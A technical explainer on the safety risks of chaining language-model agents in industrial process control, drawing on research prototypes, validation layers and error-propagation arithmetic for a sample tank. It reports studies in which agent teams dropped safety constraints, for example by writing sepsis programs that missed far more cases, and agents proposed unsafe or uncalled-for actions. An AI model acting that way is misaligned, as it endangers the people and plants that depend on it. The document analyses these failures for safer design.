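# Safety risks of chained language-model agents in industrial control

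## Industrial control and where language-model agents fit in

Industrial control is the practice of keeping a physical process, such as a chemical reaction or the treatment of drinking water, within chosen limits by measuring it and adjusting equipment in response. Engineers call the computers and networks that do this operational technology (OT). Fixed calculations handle most of the work, and human operators handle the rest. Researchers and vendors now propose giving part of the operator's job to large language models, programs that generate text one fragment at a time. They usually split the job among several programs, each doing one task and passing its result to the next. This creates a safety problem because an early mistake can reach later stages as an accepted fact, and the last stage moves real equipment.

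### A tank, a valve and a trip

Take a tank that holds 10,000 litres. A pump draws 5 litres a second from the bottom, and an inlet valve lets in anything from nothing to 10 litres a second. A level sensor measures how full the tank is, as a percentage. The valve is the actuator, the part that turns a command into a physical change. (The figures are illustrative.)

A controller joins the sensor to the valve. It compares the measured level with a target, the setpoint, which is 60% here, and moves the valve to close the gap. The usual method is proportional-integral control:

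valve opening = b + K × e + I

Here e is the setpoint minus the measured level, b is the valve opening that normally balances the outflow (50%), K is a fixed gain, and I is a running total that grows for as long as an error lasts. With a gain of 2, a level of 55% gives an error of 5, so the valve opens to 60% and lets in 6 litres a second while 5 flow out. The running total matters when conditions change permanently. If the pump starts drawing harder, I keeps growing until the level returns to the setpoint. Automatic loops like this make up regulatory control. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates an acetone plant with eight of them, each recalculating once a minute.

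The operator sits above the loop, watching trends, responding to alarms and taking supervisory actions, such as changing a setpoint or starting a spare pump. An alarm only indicates that a measurement has crossed a threshold, and the operator must decide what to do about it. The tank's alarm sounds at 80% and clears only below 78%, so that it does not switch on and off repeatedly around the limit.

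The safety instrumented system (SIS) is separate protective equipment that backs up all of this. Each of its rules is called an interlock, and the tank has one. When a second, independent level switch detects 90%, the interlock forces the inlet valve shut, whatever the controller's output, and holds it shut until someone resets the interlock. This shutdown is called a trip. A bad command that held the valve fully open would raise the level from 60% to the alarm point in under seven minutes and to the trip point in ten.

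The trip is useful because that switch is independent, so a faulty level sensor can give the controller a wrong reading without affecting the interlock. In *OperAItor*, the eleven interlocks use the simulated plant's true state, which makes the separation perfect. Real protective sensors fail too, so the simulation somewhat overstates the reliability of the SIS. Trips are also expensive, and six of the eleven interlocks stop the whole plant, so operators work hard to fix a fault before it triggers an interlock.

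### The order of authority over a command

Vyas and Mercangöz write the path from calculation to physical effect as four successive commands:

regulatory request → supervisory command → protective command → actual plant input

When the tank is at 55%, the controller computes a valve opening of 60%. An operator then lowers the setpoint to 50%, which makes the error negative, and the computed opening drops to 40%. If the independent switch trips, the command becomes zero regardless of what the controller computes or the operator sets. But grit in the valve seat may hold the valve at 40%, so water keeps flowing in even though the command to close is correct. *OperAItor* includes a fault of this kind, in which an interlock can command a hydrogen vent to open fully, but the damaged vent opens only a fifth of the way.

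In these designs, a language-model agent works at the supervisory step. It can make the same requests as an operator, and in *OperAItor* it cannot move a trip threshold or bypass an interlock. This restriction is a real protection, but it does little to ensure that a request is a good one. The simulated reactor accepts any level target between 40 and 60 kilomoles, and Vyas and Mercangöz warn that a setpoint inside the permitted range can still send the process outside safe limits.

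### What the stages of a chain do

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model reads inputs, reasons in text and issues messages or commands. An agent chain is a series of agents with separate roles, each working from the output of earlier ones. A handoff is the message one agent passes to the next.

Suppose the tank stands at 60% and the level reading drops to 45% within one second. A chain that works properly would handle it like this:

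| Stage | Receives | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Raw signals | Level 45%, was 60% a second ago; valve 50% open; outflow 5 litres a second |
| Attack or fault detection | The sensing summary | Reading implausible: sensor fault or tampering |
| Filtering | The summary and the warning | Best estimate of true level 60%; sensor reads 15 points low |
| Decision | The estimate and the permitted setpoints | Proposal: lower the setpoint to 45% |
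| Validation | The proposal and the estimate | Accept, or reject with a reason |
| Actuation | The accepted proposal | New setpoint, written to the controller |

The pump's speed supports the detection stage's conclusion. Even with the inlet shut, the pump needs 20 seconds to lower the level by one point, so a real 15-point fall would take five minutes.

The proposal is to lower the setpoint to 45% because the controller still uses the faulty sensor, which reads 15 points low. If the setpoint were unchanged, the controller would compute an error of 15, open the valve to 80%, and keep filling until the sensor read 60%, when the true level would be 75%. The alarm would not help, because it uses the same sensor and would sound only at a true level of 95%, five points above the trip. With the setpoint at 45%, the error is zero and the valve stays where it was. This works only while the sensor's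 offset stays at 15 points, and someone still has to repair the sensor.

Each stage after the first depends on what the earlier stages wrote. If the detection stage had attributed the drop to a leak, the filter, decision and check stages would all have started from that diagnosis.

Some stages don't need a language model. In *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), language models mainly plan the recovery and write the commands, while ordinary code does the monitoring and most of the validation. The paper calls each stage an agent, so the number of "agents" in a published design is a poor guide to how many language models it uses.

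### Why anyone wants this

Conventional fault handling covers the faults that engineers foresaw. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) describe how, for other faults, an operator has to combine alarms, procedures, piping diagrams and interlock lists, and then choose a way to a safe operating mode before the plant trips. Much of that material is text scattered across documents written for people, which language models are good at reading.

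*OperAItor* gives some idea of how much language-model agents could help. With only regulatory control and interlocks, 18 of its 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. With three of the four small language models tested, chains that included a validator cut that number to between 5 and 8. These figures overstate the benefit because the simulated clock stood still while the agents worked, and the baseline had no operator in the control room to start the spare pump. A trained operator would presumably have prevented some of the 18 stops too.

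The other motive is the alarm flood, in which one fault sets off many alarms in quick succession. A single failed pump can push several measurements past their limits at once, and an operator who treats each alarm as a separate problem will respond to symptoms instead of the cause. Vendors also say that experienced operators are retiring. Vimal Kapur, chief executive of Honeywell, which sells products meant to address the problem, argues that people can no longer keep up with the exceptions in refineries and hospitals (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Honeywell Technologies CEO says 50 years of automation have gotten too complex*).

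Conventional tools can relieve some of this burden. Romania's Petromidia refinery cut its alarm volume by more than 95% with Emerson's operations-management software, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Emerson helps Romania’s largest refinery reduce control system alarms by over 95%* (2026). More generally, nine government agencies, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recommend asking whether an established technique already meets the need before turning to a novel AI system, in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (December 2025). A plant whose only problem is nuisance alarms probably does not need an agent chain.

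### Why generated text and heavy equipment are a poor match

The tank's controller gives the same output whenever its measurement, setpoint and running total are the same, so an engineer can test it, certify it and know what it will do next year. A language model produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the software around it usually picks one partly at random. In the tutorial's notation, a proposed action is â ~ π(· | p), meaning that â is a random draw from a distribution that depends on the prompt p. The same plant state can therefore produce a different proposal on the next run.

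Vyas and colleagues ran each fault ten times per model in a simulated mixing unit with four tanks. When a pump was weakened, GPT-4o-mini completed the recovery in five runs and failed in five, typically because it switched on the main pump when the plan did not call for it. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all ten. Both are small models, well behind those of late 2026, so the failure rate is weak evidence about current models. But ten successful runs, let alone one successful demonstration, are also weak evidence that an agent will be reliable on equipment that has to behave correctly for years.

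Removing the randomness would make the answers repeatable, but not necessarily correct. The tutorial lists other failures: invented component names, infeasible actions, and disregard for an actuator's physical limits. Schall (2026), in *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control*, adds the lack of any built-in physical understanding. Errors are harder to undo in a plant, where a wrongly opened valve lets water in immediately, than in an office, where a person can read a bad paragraph and delete it.

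Human operators, like language models, can respond differently to the same situation, so plants use interlocks as a safeguard. The tutorial by Vyas and colleagues applies the same reasoning to language models. The model can only propose actions, an external check accepts or rejects them, and control passes to an engineered fallback after a fixed number of rejections. The nine agencies are more restrictive. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, and they advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop.

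### How far use had gone by December 2026

Most published work on full chains consists of research simulations, including *OperAItor*, *From Detection to Action* and *Neuro-Agentic Control* (Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues, 2026). *Neuro-Agentic Control* pairs a language-model planner with a forecasting model and tests the pair on a water-treatment dataset. None of the three operates physical equipment. *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes industrial applications in general as being at an early stage and often tied to predefined workflows.

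Laboratory rigs are rarer. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems*, connected agents to a small sorting station with a conveyor, a robot arm and a camera. The agents wrote a fixed-logic sorting program and installed it on a small computer. That program then ran the machine, with no language model choosing individual movements. Even so, commissioning exposed weaknesses in how the agents diagnosed problems, kept to their assigned responsibilities and verified physical behaviour.

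Products that advise operators have gone furthest commercially. ControlRooms, a Texas company, sells four agents that detect anomalies, suggest remedies, log observations and draft shift handovers. According to Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, the company says it is live at more than 30 plants, but the same announcement launches the agent system, so that count may well include plants running the company's earlier software. Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* (2026) reported that Emerson released agents for operators in July. In all these products, the agents' text can affect a valve only if a person acts on it.

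The clearest documented case of language-model agents with write access to a large working facility is at the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in Berkeley, California. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes how a system there took one typed request, looked up past settings, wrote a script, moved the accelerator's adjustable magnets through their range and plotted the effect on the beam. The system cut preparation time from several hours to a few minutes. An operator must approve every write to the control system. The agents carry out procedures that a person asked for, which is easier than responding unprompted to a worsening fault.

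Honeywell has made the boldest announcement in the process industries. In January 2026, the petrochemical company Borouge announced the completion of a proof of concept for autonomous operations at its Ruwais site in Abu Dhabi (*Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility*, 2026). In June, Honeywell presented the resulting platform, Experion Cognition, which makes "recommendations and automated decisions", according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026). A Honeywell executive spoke of bringing autonomous control rooms "into production", but the same release calls Ruwais a proof of concept and says Borouge is still assessing whether to scale it up. Honeywell describes the components as "AI models" and "AI-powered agents". Those terms also cover systems other than language models, so Ruwais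 is not a documented case of chained language-model agents.

AI already adjusts valves at a working chemical plant, run by ENEOS Materials in Japan. The software uses reinforcement learning, a numerical method that improves by trial and error, and engineers trained it on a simulator before using it on the plant's column, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Robert Lee, who heads the industrial security firm Dragos, writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* (2026) that some early adopters are exploring agents in battery farms, wind farms and mining, but he names no sites. No plant owner or vendor appears to have published a primary account of a language-model chain that changes setpoints in a process plant without a person approving each change.

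## Deciding which roles to give to language models

Designers have no published plant installation to copy, so they have to work from research prototypes, which divide the operator's job in quite different ways. The differences that matter most for safety are which roles run on a language model and which component can write to the plant.

*Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2024) gives every role on a small heater rig to a language model. *From Detection to Action*, by Vyas and colleagues, presents a framework for fault-tolerant control (keeping a plant running safely after something breaks) that uses language models mainly for two of its six roles. In Schall's design, Autonomous Action Execution, the language model reads and proposes, while fixed code checks and acts.

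| Design | Role | Job | Runs on | Can it write to the plant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater rig (2024) | Operator | Choose heater on or off | Language model | Only if the validator accepts |
| | Validator | Accept or reject the choice | Language model | No |
| | Reprompter | Revise a rejected choice | Language model | Only if the validator accepts |
| Fault-tolerant control (2026) | Monitoring | Detect and name the fault | Statistical tests or a trained detector | No |
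| | Planning | Pick the operating state to aim for | Language model | No |
| | Action | Turn the plan into commands or setpoints | Language model | Only after validation |
| | Simulation | Predict what the commands would do | Fixed code | No |
| | Validation | Approve the commands or send them back | Fixed code | Releases approved commands |
| | Reprompting | Explain a rejection to the earlier roles | Text templates, or a language model | No |
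| Autonomous Action Execution (2026) | Monitor | Read plant data and documents, propose an action | Language model | No |
| | Verification | Check the proposal | Fixed code | No |
| | Execution | Carry out what passed | Fixed code | Yes |

### The heater rig and what followed it

In the heater task, the agents had to follow a simple rule for 40 minutes, switching the heaters on below 25°C and off above 27°C. The operator agent proposed a 1 or a 0, and the validator checked it against the rule. If the validator rejected the choice, the reprompter revised it and the validator checked the revision.

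GPT-3.5 got 254 of 423 decisions right on the first try. Retries corrected another 107 and left 62 wrong, or about one decision in seven. GPT-4o got 552 of 554 right on the first try, so only two needed a retry.

Better decisions didn't produce better temperature control, though. GPT-4o's run spent 1,174 of its 2,400 seconds outside the temperature band, against 949 for the much less accurate GPT-3.5. GPT-4 did worst, at 1,337 seconds, because it was slow. It made only 128 decisions in 40 minutes, about one every 19 seconds, and the heaters stayed on their last command in between. (The paper shows one temperature trace per model, so the smaller gaps may mean little.)

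An ordinary thermostat does this job with two comparisons. The validator had to work out the right answer from the same two thresholds to check the operator's choice. A few lines of code could have done that and sent the answer straight to the heater. In any proposed role, a language model is unnecessary if the check on its output has to compute the correct output anyway.

In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) relied more on rule-based checks for validation and gave the agents a harder task: finding a recovery route through a finite-state machine (a map of operating modes and the permitted moves between them). On 180 randomly generated maps, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found a valid route within five retries. Conventional software is again a strong alternative, since a standard graph search finds a route on the first attempt whenever one exists.

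### The 2026 framework, step by step

By 2026, Vyas and colleagues had dropped the idea that every role needs a language model. They state that the model should not replace graph search, regulatory control, simulation or safety validation. One of their test cases is a simulated stirred-tank reactor, a vessel in which a reaction gives off heat and a cooling jacket removes it. Three control loops hold the inflow, level and temperature. One possible fault is fouling, in which deposits build up on the cooling surface.

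1. **Monitoring.** The temperature climbs even as the cooling valve approaches its upper limit. Software compares these readings with ranges recorded during fault-free operation and reports fouling.
2. **Planning.** A language model receives the fault and an extract from a knowledge graph, a database of how the equipment, operating states and limits relate to each other. It picks the operating state to aim for.
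3. **Action.** A second language-model agent proposes new setpoints for temperature, level and inflow. For fouling, the useful move is to cut the inflow, so that the reaction produces less heat.
4. **Simulation.** A digital twin, a simulation of the plant, runs the proposal with the fault included.
5. **Validation.** Fixed checks look for broken limits, slow recovery, overshoot and valve movements that are too fast. They return either an approval or the list of failed checks.
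6. **Reprompting.** After a rejection, this step adds the reasons to the next prompt. The reactor tests allowed five retries before a fixed fallback policy took over.

GPT-4.1-mini produced an acceptable action in 28 of 30 reactor runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23 of 30. The researchers counted every run that ended in the fallback as a failure, so a failure does not mean the reactor was unsafe. Six of GPT-4o-mini's seven failures happened when the cooling valve stuck almost closed, and retrying did not fix any of them. GPT-4.1-mini handled the same fault in all ten runs, usually after about two retries.

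In the four-tank mixing module, GPT-4.1-mini recovered from the fault in all 50 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 41. (The paper's headline totals are 60 of 60 and 51 of 60. Its per-fault results account for only 50 runs per model, and the other ten may be fault-free trials.)

When GPT-4o-mini served as both planning agent and action agent on the mixing module, the action agent spoiled good plans under one fault and gave no protection against bad ones under another. With a weakened pump, the action agent caused the unplanned starts of the main pump by reconsidering a fault that the planning agent had already allowed for. Of the 184 activations it ordered under this fault, 71 were uncalled for. With a faulty sensor, the planning agent often chose a bypass route when the normal route still worked, and the action agent carried out the bad plan perfectly.

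Vyas and colleagues suggest restricting the action agent to the equipment that the chosen route permits. For the mixing module, a designer could go further and replace the agent with a database query. The knowledge graph already lists which pumps and valves belong to each state, so the query would return the right set every time, and the 71 stray activations could not occur.

The reactor is a better candidate for a language model, because there is no stored answer for how far to cut the inflow. But a numerical optimiser using the same digital twin could also search for safe setpoints, and the study does not compare the two. Vyas and colleagues' stronger reasons for using a language model are that it can interpret fault descriptions written in ordinary language and give operators reasons they can read. They also hope to cover new faults or equipment by extending the knowledge graph instead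 of redesigning the controller.

These results depend on the large assumption that the monitoring stage identifies the fault. The experiments therefore leave out diagnosis, which is often the hard part of an operator's job. Vyas and colleagues chose small models partly because the remaining task is so structured.

### Confining the language model to observation

Schall ends the language model's role earlier. In Autonomous Action Execution, software gathers plant states, measurement trends, operating procedures and piping and instrumentation diagrams into a text document. The model reads the document and proposes an action, and it has no role after that.

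The verification code treats the piping diagram as a graph and follows its connections. It checks that the named component exists, that a command can move it, and that the proposal agrees with the position the component takes when it fails. It also checks what the action would affect downstream and whether it is on the scenario's list of forbidden actions. In a test with 43 purpose-written proposals, the code caught all the errors it was designed to cover. Schall then ran language models 50 times on synthetic scenarios. Depending on the scenario, between 10% and 70% of the runs contained an unsafe proposal, and the code caught every unsafe proposal in the categories it covers.

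That last phrase limits the result considerably. The example tank's controller exists and accepts setpoints, so a proposal to raise the level setpoint to 85% could pass every structural check unless an engineer had thought to forbid that value. The word "observation" also somewhat understates the model's role, since its reading of the plant still determines which action reaches the verification code. The design does guarantee that a language model cannot send a command by itself, which is worth having at almost any plant.

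### One agent or several

Both 2026 designs put fixed code between the language model and the equipment, but neither specifies how many language-model agents to use.

The usual argument for using several agents is that an agent with one job needs a shorter prompt and engineers can test it separately. Splitting the work also supports least privilege, the security principle that each component should have only the access its job requires. An agent that reads maintenance emails, for instance, does not need a password to the controller. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies a similar idea to equipment, with a manager agent that breaks a production task into parts and operator agents that each control a single machine module. Separate roles also help engineers trace failures. Vyas and colleagues could trace the pump failures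 to the action agent and the sensor failures to the planning agent because each agent had produced its own output.

Only the first of these benefits depends on having several agents. A single agent can put its diagnosis and proposal in separate logged fields. Engineers can deny it write access, as Schall does. The permissions that protect OperAItor's trip thresholds would work just as well for one agent.

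The argument for using fewer agents is that information gets lost when one agent passes its work to another. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) argue from the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory which implies that a summary cannot contain more information about a question than the material it summarises. An agent working from a summary therefore has at most the information the previous agent had, and usually less. In their tests on questions that require linking several facts, one agent matched or beat several when both had the same budget for reasoning.

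The computing budget matters when comparing teams of agents with single models because several agents do more computing than one. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine published studies to separate the effect of using a team from the effect of extra computing. Teams beat one quick attempt by a single model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those the advantage disappeared once the single model could make several attempts. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower than single models given repeated attempts or a matched computing budget.

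*PACE* also sets out when communication can help at all. Let Y be the fact the agents want to establish, S the evidence they all share, and X₁ to Xₙ the evidence that each agent holds alone. Messages between the agents can add information about Y only if

I(Y; X₁, …, Xₙ | S) > 0

The private evidence must contain information about Y that the shared evidence does not. Two agents that study the same level trend don't meet this condition, however long they discuss it, but they would if one of them could also see the tank's independent level switch. Discussion may still help a fallible model reason better, but so might giving one agent more time.

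Whether a team of agents outperforms a single agent also depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, with tools, prompts and computing held constant. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parallel parts, a centrally coordinated team did 81% better than one agent. On a game-planning benchmark, where each step constrains the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. Recovering a plant from a fault looks more like the game-planning task.

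The closest industrial comparison found smaller differences. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) tested three arrangements on nine factory-automation problems. A single agent and a group of agents that messaged each other directly both solved 93% on average, while a group directed by a central agent, or orchestrator, solved 87%. Fault diagnoses became diluted as they passed between agents. Removing live data on the factory's state cut the single agent's rate from 93% to 88%, so live data mattered about as much as the choice of arrangement.

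Several agents do have an advantage when the work involves a lot of accumulated text. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model the trade-off. A language model tends to make more mistakes as its context, the text it has to take into account, gets longer. A fresh agent starts with a short context but loses something at the handoff. If reliability falls steadily with length and each agent takes one step, splitting pays once the number of steps L satisfies

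L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

h is the reliability lost at each handoff, s is the length of the handoff note, and k is the length of the text each step adds. Both lengths are in tokens (words or fragments of words), and λ is the reliability lost per token. Losses are negative logarithms of the probability of success, so h = 0.02 means roughly a 2% chance of failure. With that value of h and the paper's illustrative values for the others (s = 300, k = 400, λ = 0.000005), the right-hand side is 21.5, so splitting improves reliability from 22 steps onwards.

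Anchan and Sen then tested the idea on ledgers, using gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. They used separate measurements of the two losses to predict that splitting would start to help at about 10 steps, with a plausible range of 6 to 27. In the comparison, each agent in the split system handled five transactions and wrote a note for the next agent.

| Transactions | Final balance right, one agent | Final balance right, split |
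|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

Splitting gave the best results at every length tested, but a 10% success rate is too low for running a plant. Larger models should handle more text before splitting becomes necessary.

Handoffs are probably not worthwhile in a response to one fault, which may take only half a dozen steps, but they could be for an agent that monitors a plant through a twelve-hour shift. However, the ledger agents all did the same job in turn, so the result supports restarting an agent regularly with a short, accurate note. It provides little evidence about dividing the work among specialists.

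### Who looks after the whole

Dividing the work among agents can also leave nobody responsible for the result. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams served business goals better but followed ethical requirements less well. Agents given a narrow part of a task tended to drop constraints that applied to the whole task.

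In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. One task they gave the agents was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. They repeated the comparison with five of Anthropic's Claude models, running each arrangement about 30 times per model.

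With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's programs detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A designer therefore can't use a model's capability, or its results on a different task, to predict how a team will behave.

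Transcripts of the sepsis runs pointed to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the assembled program or to fix harm when they saw it. Averaged over the five models, the share of cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. The difference shrank to 4 points after the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, so these three behaviours account for 84% of the gap. The explanation is much weaker for the recommender, where they account for only 16% and the effect was not statistically significant.

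Several natural remedies did not reliably close the gap:

- adding reviewers, even with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system
- telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety
- requiring coders to report concerns to the manager
- opening a group chat, which helped somewhat with the two most capable models on the sepsis task.

In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing the work and named one coder as safety lead, who could change any file. With Mythos Preview on the sepsis task, the lead alone raised the share of cases caught by 79 points over the ordinary team, and the lead and specification together raised it by 84. On the recommender, the combination brought teams within a few points of the single agent for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

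These agents wrote software, and no physical process depended on their output. The study also covers only one family of models. Still, the same failure could plausibly occur in a control chain. A filtering agent told to produce a best estimate of the level could detect that the estimate is inconsistent with the pump speed, but pass it on anyway because diagnosis is another agent's job.

The remedy needs some adapting for a plant, because giving a lead the power to change anything violates least privilege. A sensible compromise is to let the lead see all the evidence and stop any proposal, but not issue commands. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test a lead with such limited powers, so a designer who adopts this version has to test it.

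### A procedure, applied to the tank

The evidence favours starting with as few language-model roles as possible and making each one earn its place.

1. For every role, write down the input, the output and how to tell whether the output is right.
2. If arithmetic, a lookup, a search or a fixed rule can produce the output, use code.
3. If the output is a number or a category and the plant has plenty of labelled examples, consider a trained detector.
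4. Give a language model what remains, which will mostly be reading text that people wrote for each other. Restrict its output to a short list that includes "unknown".
5. Merge the language-model roles unless they need different evidence, different access rights or more text than one agent handles reliably.
6. Let only fixed code write to the controller, and keep the safety instrumented system separate from the whole chain.
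7. Write down the limits for the whole plant, and name one owner who can stop any action.

Suppose the tank from the previous section has a fault that is slower and harder to diagnose than a sudden 15-point drop. The level reading falls further below the level predicted from the flows, by one percentage point every 100 seconds. One point is 100 litres, so either the tank is leaking a litre a second or the sensor is drifting low. Arithmetic is enough to detect the mismatch but not to identify its cause, and a single tank has probably not leaked often enough to train a detector.

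The shift log might show whether a change in the level reading comes from a leak or from sensor drift. An entry about water on the floor suggests a leak, while an entry about work on the level sensor that morning suggests drift. Interpreting such entries is a reasonable job for a language model.

| Role | Assigned to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Code | Copies and formats measurements |
| Detection | Code | Compares the level with the measured flows |
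| Diagnosis | Language model, read-only | Reads the log and returns "leak", "drift" or "unknown", with the entry it relied on |
| Filtering | Code | Estimates the sensor's offset from the flows |
| Decision | Lookup table | Drift: lower the setpoint by the offset and call a technician. Leak or unknown: call the operator |
| Validation | Code | Caps the total setpoint correction at 10 points |
| Actuation | Code | Writes the approved setpoint |
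| Owner | Shift supervisor | Can stop the chain at any stage |

The two possible misdiagnoses have different consequences. If the agent reports drift when the tank is leaking, the chain keeps lowering the setpoint and the level falls with it. The cap stops this after 10 points, or about 17 minutes. If the agent reports a leak when the sensor is drifting, the controller keeps adding water to hold the false reading at 60%. The true level then reaches the 90% trip in about 50 minutes, again without an alarm, so the operator who goes to look for the leak has that long to find that there isn't one.

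A second language-model agent that reread the same log would add little protection against either mistake. An agent that could examine a camera image of the floor would provide new evidence, which would be a good reason to add it.

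## Tracing how an error passes along the chain

An agent chain can send a harmful command to the plant even when most of its stages perform their own tasks reasonably well. An engineer can see how this happens by following one error through the messages between stages and noting what information is lost at each handoff.

### How a slipped sensor leads to a trip

In this example, the tank is 60% full, and liquid flows in and out at 5 litres a second. The tank sits in a walled basin, and a flow meter on the basin's drain registers any leak. The sensing agent reports every five minutes. Just before one report, the level sensor slips and starts to read 15 percentage points low.

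The sensing agent reports a level of 45%, down from 60% five minutes earlier. Both numbers match the instrument, but the message omits that the entire drop took one second. The detection agent converts the 15-point drop to 1,500 litres, divides by 300 seconds and reports a leak of 5 litres a second. Dividing by one second would have given 1,500 litres a second, which is absurd for a leak and would have pointed to a sensor fault.

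The filtering agent receives this diagnosis along with the drain meter's reading of zero, which contradicts it. Because the diagnosis is presented as fact, the agent treats the meter as stuck and discards its reading. The decision agent then receives a description of a leaking, half-empty tank, with no evidence against it. It raises the setpoint to 78%, just under the 80% alarm, to build up a reserve.

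| Handoff | Message | Lost information |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing to detection | Level 45%, was 60% five minutes ago; inflow and outflow equal | The fall took one second |
| Detection to filtering | Leak of 5 litres a second | A faulty sensor would also explain the readings |
| Filtering to decision | True level 45%, leak of 5 litres a second | The drain meter reads zero |
| Decision to controller | Setpoint 78% | The new value only makes sense if there is a leak |

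The controller then works as designed, computing an error of 33 and opening the valve fully. When the true level reaches 90%, the sensor reads 75%, so the alarm stays silent, but the independent switch trips the inlet. This takes 10 to 20 minutes, depending on how fast the controller's running total grows. The interlock prevents an overflow, but the pump will empty the tank in half an hour unless someone resets the inlet.

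An engineer can locate the failure afterwards by comparing each message with the raw, time-stamped readings and stopping at the first message the readings contradict. In this case, that message is the detection agent's report of a leak. A better detection agent might not have helped, though, because the agent never received the time of the fall. Adding it to the sensing message would be an easier repair.

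People make this kind of mistake too. In 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery kept filling a distillation tower whose level transmitter showed the liquid at 2.64 metres and falling. The true level was 30 metres, according to IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers. The explosion that followed killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*.

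### Multiplying the reliability of the stages

Suppose that tests show the sensing stage is right 98% of the time, detection 95%, filtering 97% and decision 96%. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is

0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.96 ≈ 0.867

So at least one stage makes a mistake in about 133 of every 1,000 runs. A checker that catches 80% of those leaves about 27 bad runs, or 2.7% of the total. A checker that uses the same sensing summary and model as the chain probably misses many of the same mistakes. If it catches only 30%, it leaves about 93 bad runs, or 9.3%.

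The quality of the checker matters more here than the quality of any one stage. Raising detection from 95% to 99% while keeping the weak checker still leaves 6.8% of runs bad. The catch rate also has to be measured on mistakes this chain makes. A checker that catches 80% of errors in a general test set might catch only 30% of the chain's own.

The product 0.867 is the chance that no stage makes a mistake. The chance of a good outcome can be higher because errors sometimes cancel. If the sensor reads 15 points low and the decision agent lowers the setpoint by 15 points because it has misread an old note, the valve stays where it should be. Later stages can also correct earlier ones. If they corrected half of the 133 runs with a mistake, the chain would fail in about 67 runs even without a checker.

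Errors can also be correlated, and the effect depends on where. If the four stages always fail on the same runs, the chain is right 95% of the time, as often as its weakest stage. If they never fail on the same run, it is right 86% of the time. The figure for independent errors lies between the two, so correlation among the stages can help the chain by only a few percentage points or hurt it by less than one. Correlation between the chain and its checker does far more harm, raising the share of bad runs that get through from 2.7% to 9.3%.

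### Errors that an agent and its checker share

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models that judge the same claims. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two independent models with error rates of 10% and 5% would both accept 0.5% of false claims. In the worst case, the weaker model repeats every error the better one makes, and both accept 5%. Across pairs of 15 open models, the average correlation between text answers was 0.25. At that correlation, both models would accept 2.1% of false claims, about four times the independent figure.

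Taking the checker from a different model family may do less to prevent this than designers often hope. Gorbett and colleagues tested the idea with simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Pairing across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing a more accurate checker probably helps more than choosing one from a different family.

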